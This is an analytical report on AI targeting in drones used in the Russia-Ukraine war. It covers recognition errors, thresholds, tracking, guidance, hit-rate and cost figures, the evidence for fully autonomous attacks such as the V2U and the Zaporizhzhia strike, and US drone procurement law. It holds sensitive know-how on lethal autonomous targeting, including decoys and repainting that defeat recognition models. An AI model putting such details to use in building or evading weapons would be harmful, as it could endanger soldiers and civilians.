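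Recognition gets worse quickly with distance, because a distant tank may fill only a few pixels. A Ukrainian developer quoted in the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025) said that FPV cameras couldn't recognise targets 500 m away. CSIS's interviewees gave an average distance of twice that. Differences between cameras may explain much of the gap. Good cameras are expensive, especially thermal ones.

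The background can also mislead the software. Heorhii Volkov, who commands a drone unit in Ukraine's Khartiia Brigade, told Euromaidan Press in 2025 that the software had trouble with trees and mistook puddles with metallic reflections for vehicles. Both armies also use inflatable tanks and dummy guns as decoys. Russian troops have painted zebra stripes on vehicles, and have repainted aircraft and covered them with tyres, so that they no longer resemble the pictures in a model's training set. Ukraine's defence ministry says its software can tell decoys from real equipment by their shape, surface texture and heat, but gives no error rate.

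An officer in Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces told Euromaidan Press in 2026 that AI-assisted drones in battlefield tests regularly missed targets that sharp-eyed pilots could spot, although developers had trained the software on plenty of footage of Russian tanks in fields. A report by Martyshchenko for Radio Svoboda quotes an opposite account, in which the software marks a target a kilometre away before the person watching has noticed it. Both accounts could be accurate, since software doesn't get tired but a pilot can infer a tank from its tracks or a suspicious gap in a hedge.

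Merlin Hipp, founder of the German company Lancelot Systems, said that its model identifies Russian targets with over 80 per cent certainty. In his demonstration, vehicles in the background scored lower and some nearer ones reached 90 per cent. These figures appear to be the model's own confidence scores, not measurements of its accuracy. A score of 80 per cent is reliable only if about 80 per cent of the objects given that score are labelled correctly. Developers can check this on test pictures, but a new paint scheme may make the scores unreliable.

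Even a correct label describes only what an object looks like. ZIR, a Ukrainian company, trained its model to recognise civilian cars, minivans and trucks as well as infantry, artillery and tanks. That may help a drone avoid a family car, but the label can't show whether a minivan is carrying soldiers or a truck is carrying food. A person watching the same video may not be able to tell either, though they might know from other reports who uses the road.

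### Setting the confidence threshold

Someone has to choose the confidence score above which the software marks an object for a pilot or attacks it. With a lower threshold, the software finds more real targets but also raises more false alarms.

Suppose a drone searches an area behind the front that contains 100 military vehicles and 10,000 other objects, such as cars, tractors, sheds and puddles. At a low threshold the software finds 90 per cent of the military vehicles and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the other objects. At a high threshold it finds 60 per cent and wrongly flags 0.5 per cent. The same software then searches a stretch of the front with 100 military vehicles and only 100 other objects.

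| Area | Threshold | Military vehicles found | Military vehicles missed | False alarms | Share of alarms that are false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behind the front | Low | 90 | 10 | 500 | 85% |
| Behind the front | High | 60 | 40 | 50 | 45% |
| At the front | Low | 90 | 10 | 5 | 5% |

The software is equally good in both places, but behind the front 85 per cent of its alarms are false at the low threshold. Real targets are so rare there that the 5 per cent of other objects it wrongly flags far outnumber them. Raising the threshold removes nine-tenths of the false alarms, but it also makes the drone miss 40 military vehicles instead of 10, and almost half of the remaining alarms are still false. A model that works well in trenches could therefore be dangerous over a town.

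An error rate is hard to interpret without knowing what it is a percentage of. CSIS gives a false-positive rate of 1.6 per cent for Zvook, a network of ground microphones that recognises drones and missiles by their sound. This could mean that 1.6 per cent of its alarms are false, which would be excellent, or that 1.6 per cent of harmless sounds set off an alarm. In the second case, a station that picks up 1,000 cars and tractors a day would raise 16 false alarms, perhaps more than the number of drones that pass.

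A false alarm wastes a few seconds if a pilot checks each detection, but it wastes the drone and may kill someone if the drone attacks everything above the detection threshold.

### Locking on and tracking

Tracking is easier than recognition because the software only has to find the same object again. The pilot or the recognition model marks the object in one frame, and the tracker searches for the same pattern in the next frame and calculates its new position. Manufacturers call this pixel lock, and in its simplest form it doesn't need a label for the object.

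CSIS watched a demonstration by The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company that sells a guidance module for FPV drones. The pilot found a moving truck on a poor analogue video feed and flipped a switch, and a red square appeared around the truck. One algorithm then tracked the truck while another flew the drone, and a neural network kept adjusting the truck's outline.

A tracker can lose its target behind trees or smoke, or when the target turns and shows a different side. It can also drift onto a similar object nearby. A video from January 2024 showed a Russian Lancet loitering munition lock onto an armoured vehicle, then swerve at the last moment and hit a pile of debris, according to the Institute for the Study of War.

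Some products combine tracking with recognition, so when the pilot marks a target roughly, the lock moves to the nearest likely one. *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming* (Pavlov and Hunder, 2025) quotes a Ukrainian pilot with the call sign Mex, whose system recognises cars and motorcycles and adjusts his aim to the car. This makes up for an unsteady hand or a blurred picture. But if two cars are close together, the software may lock onto the one the pilot didn't choose.

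### Flying the last few hundred metres

Terminal guidance continuously steers the drone using the target's position in the camera image and the drone's own motion. It corrects for wind and the target's movement.

Onboard guidance often has to work for only a few seconds. Russian portable jammers protect a radius of roughly 200 to 300 m around valuable equipment. A drone flying at 100 km/h covers 300 m in about 11 seconds, so if it locks on to its target from outside that radius, it has to steer itself through the jamming for only about that long. Onboard steering also helps where there is no jamming. People interviewed by CSIS described delays of two to three seconds in the radio signal. A truck driving at 60 km/h travels 33 to 50 m in that time, so the pilot is steering towards a place the truck has already left.

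Manufacturers say their software can hit fast-moving vehicles. CSIS reports a maximum target speed of 80 km/h for the widely used VGI-9 system and 64 km/h for ZIR's, which has a precision of about 90 cm. But Bohdan, a pilot in Ukraine's 110th Brigade whose unit tested AI targeting, told Euromaidan Press in 2025 that it was "still raw, unfinished tech" that had trouble with a vehicle driving over uneven ground. The angle of attack may explain part of the disagreement. A drone that chases a truck from behind closes in slowly and has time to correct its course. It has much less time if it meets the truck head-on, and if it approaches from the side, it has to keep correcting as the truck crosses its path.

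The software usually aims at the whole vehicle. Interviewees told CSIS that they expected a hit within a "reasonable radius", which probably means the drone would hit the tank, but not necessarily where its armour is thin. If the link still works, a VGI-9 pilot can nudge the drone towards a weaker spot.

Terminal guidance only works if the drone gets close enough to its target to lock on. In the summer of 2024, the head of a Ukrainian drone company said that the Russians were placing jammers along the front line, so pilots were losing contact with their drones soon after launch. Some systems can hold a steady height, speed and direction through a jammed area, and the link may return on the other side. The developer who complained about FPV cameras said that terminal guidance normally worked on fixed-wing drones flying longer distances, but that crews struggled to get quadcopters within range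 of a target.

### Coordinating several drones

Coordination software receives the target or area that a person has assigned and messages from each drone about its position and condition. It works out which drone should attack first and when, and sends another if the first one fails. By 2025, Ukrainian forces had flown more than a hundred missions with such software from the company Swarmer.

The number of messages between drones grows faster than the group itself. If every drone reports directly to every other, six drones need 30 message streams and 100 drones need 9,900. Early versions of the Ukrainian system overloaded their networks with data, according to Straight Arrow News' *Ukraine deploys AI-powered drone swarms against Russian forces*. Direct links between drones are less vulnerable to jamming than links back to a pilot, but they can still fail. Drones could instead recognise each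 other by camera. In May 2025 a Ukrainian electronic-warfare specialist reported a group of six Russian drones with differently coloured wings, apparently for this purpose.

The drones in a group may also all make the same mistake. If ten drones carry the same recognition model and it classifies an inflatable tank as real, all ten may attack the decoy. Sending more drones compensates for crashes and jamming, which affect only some of them, but does little about an error they all share.

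People disagree about what counts as a swarm. Scientific American's *How Drone Swarms Work* counts drones as a swarm if they fly without continuous human steering and identify targets by themselves. CSIS requires them to communicate and adjust their actions together, and found only small-scale experiments in Ukraine that met this definition. CSIS's definition is more useful here because 50 drones that each find their own target without exchanging information are carrying out 50 separate attacks.

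### How often guided drones hit

The best-known figures come from CSIS, whose interviewees said that autonomous navigation, here mainly terminal guidance, raised the success rate from around 10 to 20 per cent to around 70 to 80 per cent. People from several Ukrainian military organisations and companies agreed on the figures, but CSIS didn't count any strikes itself. CSIS describes the improvement as "three to four times", but the midpoints of its ranges, 15 and 75 per cent, imply a fivefold increase. The gain also depends heavily on the pilot's skill. CSIS found that most missions with cheap FPV drones had a success rate of 10 to 15 per cent, while highly skilled pilots achieved 30 to 50 per cent. For a pilot who already hits 40 per cent of the time, a rise to 75 per cent is less than a doubling.

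An earlier official estimate of ordinary crews' hit rate was higher. In July 2024 a Ukrainian official said that most FPV units hit their targets 30 to 50 per cent of the time and new pilots as little as 10 per cent, according to Reuters' *Ukraine’s AI drones are now actively deployed in combat*. The official predicted that AI could raise the rate to around 80 per cent. CSIS's later figure is close to this forecast but doesn't independently confirm it, since CSIS may have heard the same expectation from people in the same small industry.

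Manufacturers' claims vary more. The Fourth Law's module costs $50 to $100. Defence Matters reported the company's claim of two to four times as many hits for about 10 per cent extra cost, and noted that nobody had published independent test data. In Litnarovych's article for UNITED24 Media, the company claimed two to five times the success for 10 to 20 per cent more. Vyriy's founder said that about nine in ten of its drones succeed once the autopilot is engaged. That excludes drones that crashed, lost their link or found nothing before then. If only half the drones lock on, a 90 per cent success rate from there means that 45 per cent of launches succeed.

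Adoption has grown since those estimates. Breaking Defense reported in March 2025 that about 0.5 per cent of Ukraine's drones had AI guidance and that the military probably wanted it on at least half of its 2025 purchases. Axe (2026), in *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere*, writes that AI guidance spread widely on FPV drones from 2025 and on middle-strike drones in 2026, and considers earlier disappointment out of date. The newest percentage is for the Hornet, a fixed-wing middle-strike drone. A Russian Telegram channel that analyses Ukrainian drones gives it a "success rate above 80%", according to Modern Ghana's *How a kamikaze drone partially operated by AI is attacking Russian convoys*.

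| Source | Who supplied the figure | Without guidance | With guidance | Meaning of "success" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reuters | Ukrainian official, July 2024 | 30–50%; as low as 10% for new pilots | About 80%, a forecast | Hitting the target |
| CSIS | Ukrainian officers and companies | 10–20% | 70–80% | Hitting within a "reasonable radius" |
| Defence Matters | The Fourth Law | – | Two to four times as many | Hitting the target |
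| League of Ukrainian Canadians | Vyriy's founder | – | About 90% after the autopilot engages | Unclear |
| Modern Ghana | Russian Telegram channel, 2026 | – | Above 80%, Hornet only | Unclear |

None of these figures measures how often a drone destroys its target. The Russian channel has little reason to exaggerate a Ukrainian weapon's success, but it would know more about the Hornets that arrived than about those that crashed on the way, which would make the rate look too high. Terminal guidance also already worked better on fixed-wing drones like the Hornet, so the rate is a poor guide to how well FPV quadcopters perform.

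Confirming hits is difficult because jamming often cuts the video before impact. The software company NORDA Dynamics told Reuters in 2024 that it had delivered over 10,000 copies of its targeting software to drone manufacturers. It could say that three tanks had "definitely" been destroyed and that there had been many strikes on supply targets. Ukraine has since made recording more systematic. Its president announced that drones struck nearly 820,000 targets in 2025 and that the military records each strike. Ukraine built about 4.5 million drones that year, or roughly five or six for every recorded strike. This isn't a hit rate, since some drones were for reconnaissance, some were still in storage, and bombers can strike more than once. Comparing guided and unguided drones would require the number of launches of each against similar targets.

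Army Technology reports that fibre-optic drones, which are immune to jamming, still miss as much as 80 per cent of the time, so jamming can't account for all failures. Guidance software can correct a pilot's poor aim, but it can't help when there is no target to hit.

Badly installed software may be worse than none. Ukrainian forces first used AI-guided drones on a large scale in March 2024. Viktor Sakharchuk of the developer Twist Robotics said interest had collapsed by June because a company had sold cheap do-it-yourself kits without training and soldiers concluded that guidance didn't work. A year later, Volkov said his unit found AI targeting most useful when a target was already burning and clearly visible.

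Guidance very probably raises the hit rate, especially for inexperienced pilots and where the jammer is close to the target. A fivefold gain across the front is much less certain. An army's overall gain can also be smaller than the gain per guided drone if only some of its drones have guidance. Breaking Defense predicted "easily a twelve-fold increase in killing power" if half the drones had guidance and were each three or four times as likely to hit. But if the total number of drones stayed the same and the other half performed as before, there would be only two to two and a half times as many hits.

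### What a hit costs

If each attempt has the same chance of success and doesn't affect the next, the average cost per hit is the price of a drone divided by its success rate. A $500 drone that succeeds 15 per cent of the time costs $500 / 0.15, or about $3,333 per hit. If adding a $50 module raises the success rate to 75 per cent, the cost per hit falls to $550 / 0.75, or about $733.

| Drone | Success rate | Drones per hit | Cost per hit |
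|---|---|---|---|
| $500, unguided | 15% | 6.7 | $3,333 |
| $550, guided | 75% | 1.3 | $733 |
| $550, guided | 45% | 2.2 | $1,222 |
| $550, guided | 30% | 3.3 | $1,833 |
| $550, guided | 16.5% | 6.1 | $3,333 |

Guidance is still good value if it only doubles the success rate. At $50 per drone, it breaks even if it raises the rate from 15 to 16.5 per cent. At the $150 that Brave1's head of AI estimated for simple targeting software, it breaks even at 19.5 per cent. Skilled pilots gain less from guidance. For a pilot with a 40 per cent success rate, each hit with unguided $500 drones costs $1,250. Raising that rate to 75 per cent with $50 guidance cuts the cost per hit by about two-fifths, compared with more than three-quarters for a pilot who starts at 15 per cent.

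These prices are illustrative but realistic. Vyriy charges 18,500 hryvnias, just over $400, for a drone with The Fourth Law's module. A night version from The Fourth Law costs 48,000 hryvnias, or about $1,100, according to razomua.media's *FPV at the price of a smartphone*. At a 75 per cent success rate, the night drone would cost about $1,470 per hit.

Guidance software may help Ukraine more by saving crew time than by saving money. CSIS's interviewees said a target that used to take eight or nine drones often took one or two with guidance. Soldiers can learn the autonomous functions in 30 minutes to a day, so the army can also draw on more people.

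Dividing a drone's price by its average success rate understates the cost of hitting every target if some are much harder to hit than others. Suppose half the targets are in the open, where a $550 drone hits 90 per cent of the time, and half are in woods, where it hits 10 per cent of the time. The average success rate is 50 per cent, which suggests a cost of $1,100 per hit. But a unit that keeps trying until it has hit every target will spend, on average, $611 on each one in the open and $5,500 on each one in the woods, or about $3,060 per target overall.

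A hit can also be worth less if the software steers the drone into the wrong part of the vehicle. Suppose a skilled pilot flying a $500 drone by hand hits a tank 40 per cent of the time, and half of those hits destroy it. Each destroyed tank then costs $2,500. If a $550 guided drone hits 75 per cent of the time but only a quarter of its hits destroy the tank, each destroyed tank costs about $2,930, even though each hit costs much less.

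## How much autonomy drones have had in combat

Most of the guided drones in those estimates attacked something that a pilot had already picked. Claims that a drone picked its own target are rarer and much harder to check. Assessing each case requires knowing who chose the target, what the software did after launch, and who reported it. The source matters because manufacturers and governments at war supply most of the evidence.

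### The Harpy

Israel's Harpy is the oldest and least disputed case. Its users choose an area, and the weapon searches it for radar signals, selects a transmitter and destroys it. Just Security considers the Harpy arguably autonomous based on how it works, not on reports of particular strikes.

A drone that homes in on radar signals has a much easier task than one that uses a camera. An air-defence radar reveals its position when it transmits, and few civilian objects produce a similar signal. The drone targets the radar itself, though the attack may also kill the crew. Later disputes have mostly been about whether software has begun to select vehicles and people.

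### Libya, 2020

In March 2020, forces backing the UN-supported government in Tripoli drove back the troops of Khalifa Haftar, a rival commander. A year later, a UN panel of independent experts wrote that drones had "hunted down and remotely engaged" Haftar's retreating troops and supply convoys. The panel named the Kargu-2, a small Turkish quadcopter that dives into its target, among the "lethal autonomous weapons systems" involved. A case study by the International Committee of the Red Cross, *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, reproduces the passage.

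The panel's wording leaves unclear whether any drone chose its own target. The panel attributed the attacks to armed drones "or" autonomous weapons, so it did not link any particular attack to the Kargu-2. It also said the autonomous weapons could attack without a data link to their operators. That could describe a drone that searched for its own targets or one that finished an attack on a target its operator had marked. The phrase "fire, forget and find" suggests the first reading, while "remotely engaged" fits the second better.

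Many news reports treated this as possibly the first time an autonomous drone had killed someone. The panel wrote that Haftar's forces suffered "significant casualties" from drones of both kinds, but as the ICRC case study points out, it did not explicitly say that the autonomous ones had killed anyone. Live Science's *AI drone may have 'hunted down' and killed soldiers in Libya* reported that remnants of a Kargu-2 had been found in Libya, so at least one was probably there. The model can fly manually or autonomously, according to KPBS (2021), and the remnants don't show which mode it was in.

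STM, the manufacturer, says that a human operator is meant to carry out the entire Kargu-2 strike, and it disputes that the drone acted autonomously in Libya. The company has an obvious interest in denying this, but its denial is consistent with the passage the panel published, and the Libya case is weaker evidence of autonomous attack than its fame suggests.

### A test near Bakhmut, 2024

In June 2026 Alexander Kokhanovskyy, the chief executive of the Ukrainian manufacturer Aero Center, described a test two years earlier in which ten quadcopters flew towards the front near Bakhmut. According to Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026), the drones had instructions to destroy everything they encountered. If that is accurate, software selected the targets within an area that people had chosen.

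Nobody watched the test because the drones sent back no live video. Particle.news' *Ukrainian Maker Says Fully Autonomous Drones Killed Soldiers in 2024 Test* reports that later reconnaissance found "a couple" of dead Russian soldiers and a destroyed truck. However, a body found afterwards near Bakhmut in 2024 was poor evidence of which weapon had killed the man. Kokhanovskyy's company sells drones and may benefit from the story, though admitting to such a test also risks legal trouble. He says there was only one such test.

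### Russia's V2U

The V2U, a small Russian winged drone with a 3 kg warhead, is the strongest candidate for a fully autonomous attack drone in regular use. Ukraine's military intelligence directorate first noticed it at an event in Kazan in September 2024 and published details in June 2025, according to Long War Journal's *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia’s new V2U autonomous loitering munition* (2025). Serhii Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian radio specialist known as Serhii Flash, had been reporting its attacks since May. He counted 30 to 50 flights a day in three areas of the front and assumed the Russians were using them to train the software.

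If Russia kept up that rate, it would have launched 900 to 1,500 V2Us a month. By comparison, CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* (April 2026) reports about 400 launches of Russia's Lancet loitering munition in September 2025. So the V2U was apparently more than a handful of prototypes, although the Institute for the Study of War judged in June 2025 that neither side was yet using AI drones at scale.

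Captured V2Us carry a camera, a laser altimeter and an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a small computer that can run image-recognition models. The software reportedly includes YOLOv5, a widely used object-detection program. Ukrainian intelligence said the drone could search for and select targets by itself. United24 Media's *Ukrainian Intelligence Reveals Specifications of Russia’s AI-Powered V2U Strike Drone* reported that, according to the same agency, operators could also fly the V2U by hand over a mobile-phone network, using a Ukrainian SIM card. A person might therefore still have been choosing the targets in mid-2025.

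CSIS reports that V2U drones intercepted in June and July 2025 had mobile modems, while those intercepted in October and November had no modem or other external communication system. Once one of the later drones had taken off, nobody could choose its target or call off the attack.

A drone without a radio can fly to coordinates that someone entered before launch, as a cruise missile does, so a missing modem doesn't prove that software chose the target. The case that the V2U chose its own targets therefore also depends on its recognition software and on what witnesses saw it do.

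The most cited incident took place over the village of Velykyi Burluk on 24 May 2025. Beskrestnov reported that seven V2Us formed a circle in the air and then dived at cars and people in the marketplace, according to Calibre Defence's *Russia’s V2U autonomous drone is striking targets in Ukraine*. CSIS, apparently describing the same attack, writes that the drones abandoned a planned mission after detecting the crowd, but people on the ground probably could not have known the plan. V2Us recovered in the following weeks still had modems, so an operator watching the video might have sent the seven drones to the marketplace.

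It is also unclear what the V2U looks for. Calibre Defence thought it would easily recognise armoured vehicles, but soldiers near the front often travel in civilian cars, which software could hardly distinguish from other civilian cars. CSIS writes that the drone relies on contrast, shape and motion "rather than semantic classification". That is hard to reconcile with YOLOv5, which is designed to label objects.

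### Operation Spiderweb

In Operation Spiderweb in June 2025, Ukraine used quadcopters to attack airfields deep inside Russia. Operators selected the final target groups on their screens, according to Just Security. If a drone lost its signal, its software could correct the flight path, identify and prioritise targets in the camera image, and complete the attack.

The attack was semi-autonomous because people had selected the group of aircraft, even if the software sometimes decided which one to hit. Pilots may have flown the whole attack by hand where the link held, so the software's abilities don't show how often the drones needed them.

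On 29 May Ukraine's digital minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, announced a "mother drone" that he said could find targets by itself and strike them with two FPV drones up to 300 km away. A Ukrainian start-up said that its own version had already flown autonomous missions against Russian targets. The Institute for the Study of War considered it unclear how autonomous such drones really were, because Ukraine and Russia were still testing them.

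### Interceptors and convoy attacks

Ukraine began using piloted interceptor drones widely in August 2025 and added AI guidance to some of them that November. By June 2026, the manufacturer SkyFall said its interceptors had made dozens of AI-assisted strikes on Shahed-type drones, out of thousands of interceptions overall. *AI Is Making Ukraine Anti-Drone Systems Faster, More Accurate and Deadlier* (JL, 2026) republished the New York Times report by Maria Varenikova that gave the figure.

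Varenikova watched SkyFall test an interceptor against a replica Shahed. The software detected the replica long before the pilot could have, and put a green square around it on the screen. The pilot flew closer until the replica's shape was clear, ordered the software to follow it, and then let go of the controls. When the interceptor was close enough to hit the replica, the pilot pressed a button to approve the final attack.

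Fedorov, by then defence minister, said that another company, MaXon, had automated 95 per cent of the interception process. The interceptor is still semi-autonomous, because the operator selects the target and authorises the attack. SkyFall says it is testing interceptors that would launch automatically when radar detects a raid.

During the same tests, SkyFall employees walked around a clearing pretending to be Russian soldiers. The software on one drone locked onto a man with the call sign Forest and waited for the pilot to order it to attack or stand down. The drone could evidently have attacked without the order, but the company had chosen to keep requiring the pilot's approval. Varenikova notes that telling friendly troops from enemy ones remains a major challenge.

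Ukraine's middle-strike drones have been attacking Russian supply convoys heavily since spring 2026, up to about 240 km behind the front. Axe calls them "autonomous attack drones" in a subheading, but he describes terminal guidance, so operators probably chose the targets in most of these attacks. Beskrestnov, now a government adviser, said in September that Ukraine was not yet using autonomous target selection on a large scale, according to the Russian state broadcaster RT (2026).

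### Zaporizhzhia, July 2026

On 6 July 2026 a small Russian drone flew towards a petrol station in the city of Zaporizhzhia, hit a wall and exploded. It killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two other people (Kramer 2026, New York Times). Ukrainian officials and specialists who examined the wreckage said that operators had directed the drone to that station and that its software chose a target in the last part of the flight. The Insider reported that the Russians had trained the drone to recognise propane tanks, but that it failed to steer around a nearby building.

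The physical evidence is better than in Libya. *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three* (Katola, 2026) reports that investigators recovered a Jetson Orin and unencrypted object-recognition code. The software apparently chose a target, but it was looking for a tank of gas, not for people as the title might suggest. The drone missed the tank, and three people died.

Whether the attack was fully autonomous depends on what counts as the target. A person selected the petrol station, and the software selected the propane tank as the part of it to hit. The Pentagon's definition doesn't settle which was the target, because it doesn't specify whether a petrol station is one target or a place containing several.

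*Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that experts believed the three deaths were the first Russia had inflicted without a human in the loop. Yet CSIS had written in April that Russia kept developing the V2U "despite resulting civilian casualties". Both statements can be true only if a person was still involved in the earlier V2U attacks that caused casualties. The Insider and Ruberry both retell the New York Times report, so they add little confirmation.

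Russian sources have boasted about similar technology. In August a Russian commander with the call sign Balu said that his side was attacking with drones that pick out Ukrainian uniforms, according to RT. On the Ukrainian side, Beskrestnov said that Russian software could recognise a soldier by his weapon. The two sides rarely agree, but each has a reason to exaggerate, Russia to frighten Ukrainian troops and Ukraine to alarm its allies. Neither statement establishes that the drones attack without human approval.

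### What wreckage can show

Investigators often recover a drone's remains but no record of its commands. A Jetson computer in the wreckage could have run a fully autonomous attack or only handled navigation or tracking. The Western manufacturers Helsing and Skydio also use Jetsons. The recognition code is more informative because it can show what the developers trained the software to find, but it may not show whether the crew had switched on automatic attack or whether someone approved the target by radio just before impact. A command log would answer both questions, if the drone kept one and its memory survived the explosion.

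Investigators can sometimes learn more about a drone's autonomy from which parts are missing than from those they find. A V2U without a modem or any other communications link could not have received approval during its flight. Kronshtadt, a Russian manufacturer, promoted its large Orion drone as gradually becoming autonomous. But Ukrainian specialists who took captured Orions apart found no advanced onboard computers of the kind autonomy software usually needs, and CSIS concluded that the Orion was an ordinary piloted drone with some automated assistance.

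Video provides a separate check on manufacturers' claims. ZALA said its Lancet drone had hit fast-moving Ukrainian naval drones, which seemed to show that software controlled the final approach. Ukrainian specialists who studied the footage for CSIS thought the manoeuvres looked like a human pilot's. Their reading of the flight path could be wrong, but a Lancet operator has also said that he switches the AI on himself during the final phase.

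### Whether anyone has fielded full autonomy

CSIS seems to have given conflicting answers in 2026 about whether anyone has fielded fully autonomous systems. In an April study, Bondar (2026) concluded that Russia "has likely fielded a fully autonomous unmanned system in combat", but described the overall result as "not comprehensive autonomy". *Defining Autonomy*, which Bondar co-wrote and CSIS published that summer, states that no one had fielded "true end-to-end edge autonomy", and later that Russia was "already fielding fully autonomous systems".

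Most of the disagreement comes from different definitions of autonomy. CSIS uses "end-to-end edge autonomy" to mean that people give a drone only a goal, and the drone then plans its route, navigates without GPS, finds and identifies the target, and decides how to strike. The Pentagon's definition is easier to meet because it covers only selecting and engaging the target. A V2U that follows a route its crew loaded, recognises a truck and dives into it would meet the Pentagon's definition but not CSIS's. The same would be true of the Harpy.

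CSIS qualified its claim about the V2U with "likely" in April, then dropped the word in the summer without offering new evidence about the drone. The firmer wording appears in an argument that the United States should start experimenting with autonomy at once, which is more persuasive if Russia is further ahead. A November study by the Molfar Intelligence Institute (2026), a Ukrainian research group, is more careful. It treats Russian weapons that lock onto a target and continue after losing contact as already in use, but cites Ukrainian intelligence for the claim that there are also weapons that search for their own targets.

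"Fielded" is also ambiguous. If the Bakhmut test happened as described, it was a fully autonomous attack in combat, but a single test does not amount to fielding a weapon.

### What the record establishes

| Case | Intended target | Who or what chose it | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harpy, from the early 1990s | Radars | Software | The weapon's design |
| Kargu-2, Libya, 2020 | Troops and convoys | Unknown | UN panel's account; remnants |
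| Bakhmut test, 2024 | Anything in the area | Software, if the account is true | Manufacturer's account |
| V2U, from 2025 | Probably vehicles; perhaps people | Probably software in the later version | Captured drones; Ukrainian observers |
| Operation Spiderweb, June 2025 | Targets at airfields | Operators | Independent analysis |
| AI-assisted interceptors, from November 2025 | Drones | Operators | Manufacturer's count; a test that a journalist watched |
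| Middle-strike drones, 2026 | Supply vehicles | Probably operators | Independent analysis |
| Zaporizhzhia, July 2026 | Propane tanks | Operators chose the station, software the tank | Wreckage; Ukrainian officials |

Since late 2025, Russia has probably used attack drones that are fully autonomous by the Pentagon's definition. The best evidence is the V2Us without modems, and almost all of it comes from Ukraine. Ukraine is not neutral, but it has given details that outsiders can check, naming the computer, the suppliers and the months in which the design changed. A published flight log or an independent examination of several intact drones would make the case much stronger.

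The evidence is weakest for attacks on people. The UN panel didn't identify anyone whom a Kargu-2 had killed, nobody saw the deaths near Bakhmut, and the drone in Zaporizhzhia was searching for something other than people. At Velykyi Burluk the drones reportedly dived at a crowd, but a pilot may have been flying them. Software has quite possibly picked out a person and killed them without anyone's approval, most likely in Ukraine, but no public case proves it.

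## Which buyers may use which drones

Many of the drones in those combat cases contained civilian parts, and a large share of such parts comes from China. A Ukrainian unit can buy a DJI Mavic from a shop and fly it the same day, but an American military unit may not. An American police force may be allowed to, depending on who pays for the drone, which state the force is in and when the model came onto the market. The US rules have built up since 2019 in separate laws for different buyers, and these laws don't all forbid the same thing.

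### The armed forces and their contractors

Section 848 of the annual defence policy act for fiscal 2020 bars the US Defense Department from buying or operating drones made in China or by Chinese companies. The ban also covers other companies' drones if they contain Chinese flight controllers, radios, data links, cameras or gimbals (the motorised mounts that steady a camera), or if they use Chinese ground-control systems, operating software or online data storage. Section 848 does not list motors, but a separate law restricts the military's use of Chinese magnets, which are in most cheap drone motors.

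The defense secretary can waive section 848 in individual cases by certifying to Congress that the national interest requires it. The forces may also fly Chinese drones for some purposes, such as intelligence work and training troops to shoot drones down.

Section 817 of the 2023 act added Russia, Iran and North Korea to the list of countries. It also extended the ban to contractors. Since October 2024 the department may not sign a contract with a company that uses drones from DJI or other covered makers to do the work. A surveyor hired to map an Army base cannot use a DJI drone for that job, but can still fly it for other customers.

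DJI has also been on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies since October 2022. Chu (2026), in *US appeals court's order to reconsider DJI's Pentagon listing*, explains that the department may not contract with listed companies, and that a broader ban covers buying their products through third parties. These restrictions add little to section 848 for drones, though DJI says it has lost a lot of civilian business because of the label.

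### Federal agencies and federal grants

The American Security Drone Act, which became law in December 2023, extended the restrictions to the rest of the federal government. Its ban on purchases took effect immediately. Since 22 December 2025 it has also barred agencies from operating drones from covered Chinese makers, with exceptions for work such as fighting wildfires and search and rescue. The act restricts drones based on who made or assembled them, so an American drone with a Chinese camera can comply with the act but still violate the Pentagon's rules.

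The act affects police and fire services through their federal grants. Since the same date in 2025, nobody may use money from a federal grant or contract to buy or operate these drones. A city that already owns a DJI drone may therefore be barred from using a federal grant to pay for its batteries or its pilots' hours. But the act still lets state and local police and emergency services buy and fly the drones with their own money. Federal agencies can also waive the bans with approval from the White House budget office. The bans expire in December 2028 unless Congress renews them.

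### State bans and the Blue UAS list

Some states have gone further than Congress. Florida's rules, in force since April 2023, bar state and local agencies from using drones from China and several other countries, regardless of who paid for them. Agencies had to ground drones that still worked, and the legislature set aside $25 million for replacements. Arkansas's 2023 law stopped new purchases but gave agencies several years to retire the drones they had. These laws apply only to public bodies, so a private company in Florida can still fly a Chinese drone such as DJI's Mavic.

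The Blue UAS list, by contrast, names drones that the military can buy. The Pentagon started it in 2020, and the Defense Contract Management Agency now runs it. Wiley's *FCC Issues Exemptions, Clarifications for Sweeping Prohibition of Foreign-Made Drones* (2026) describes it as two lists, one of complete drones and the other of compliant components and software. Assessors check a product's cybersecurity, hardware and supply chain before they list it, so each unit doesn't have to investigate where the radio came from. A drone can satisfy section 848 without being on the list. No federal law requires police forces to choose from it, but it is a convenient guide for those that depend on federal grants. Since January 2026, being on the list has also mattered for civilian sales because of the Covered List.

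### The Covered List

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) regulates radio equipment, and almost every drone contains a radio. A new model needs FCC authorisation before anyone can import or sell it in the United States, and equipment on the FCC's Covered List can't be authorised. The list therefore limits what shops can sell, but it doesn't prohibit flying any drone.

Until December 2025 the list covered only named companies, such as Huawei and ZTE. The defence act for fiscal 2025 required the FCC to add equipment from DJI and Autel, another Chinese drone maker, by 22 December unless a security agency found that it posed no undue risk. On 21 December a group of government agencies judged that all foreign-made drones and critical components, including flight controllers, navigation systems and communications systems, posed an unacceptable risk. The FCC added them all to the list the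 next day, which put French and Japanese manufacturers under the same rule as DJI. According to Mondaq, this was the first time the list had included a whole category of product.

Models that were already authorised stayed on sale, and the FCC (2025) stressed that owners could keep flying them. But manufacturers can't change those models in ways that would need a new authorisation. If a supplier stops making a radio chip, for example, the drone's manufacturer may not be able to switch to another chip and keep selling the drone.

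The FCC began making exceptions within weeks. On 7 January 2026, at the Pentagon's request, it exempted everything on the Blue UAS list and anything that met the Buy American standard. To meet that standard, a drone must be manufactured in the United States, and American parts must make up more than 65 per cent of the cost of its components. A drone with $1,000 worth of parts would fail if it had imported motors and an imported battery costing $250 in total and an imported camera costing $150, because only 60 per cent of the cost would be American. A company can also apply to the Pentagon or the Department of Homeland Security for a Conditional Approval. It must give the country of origin of every component and a plan to move production to the United States. In June the FCC also exempted toy drones.

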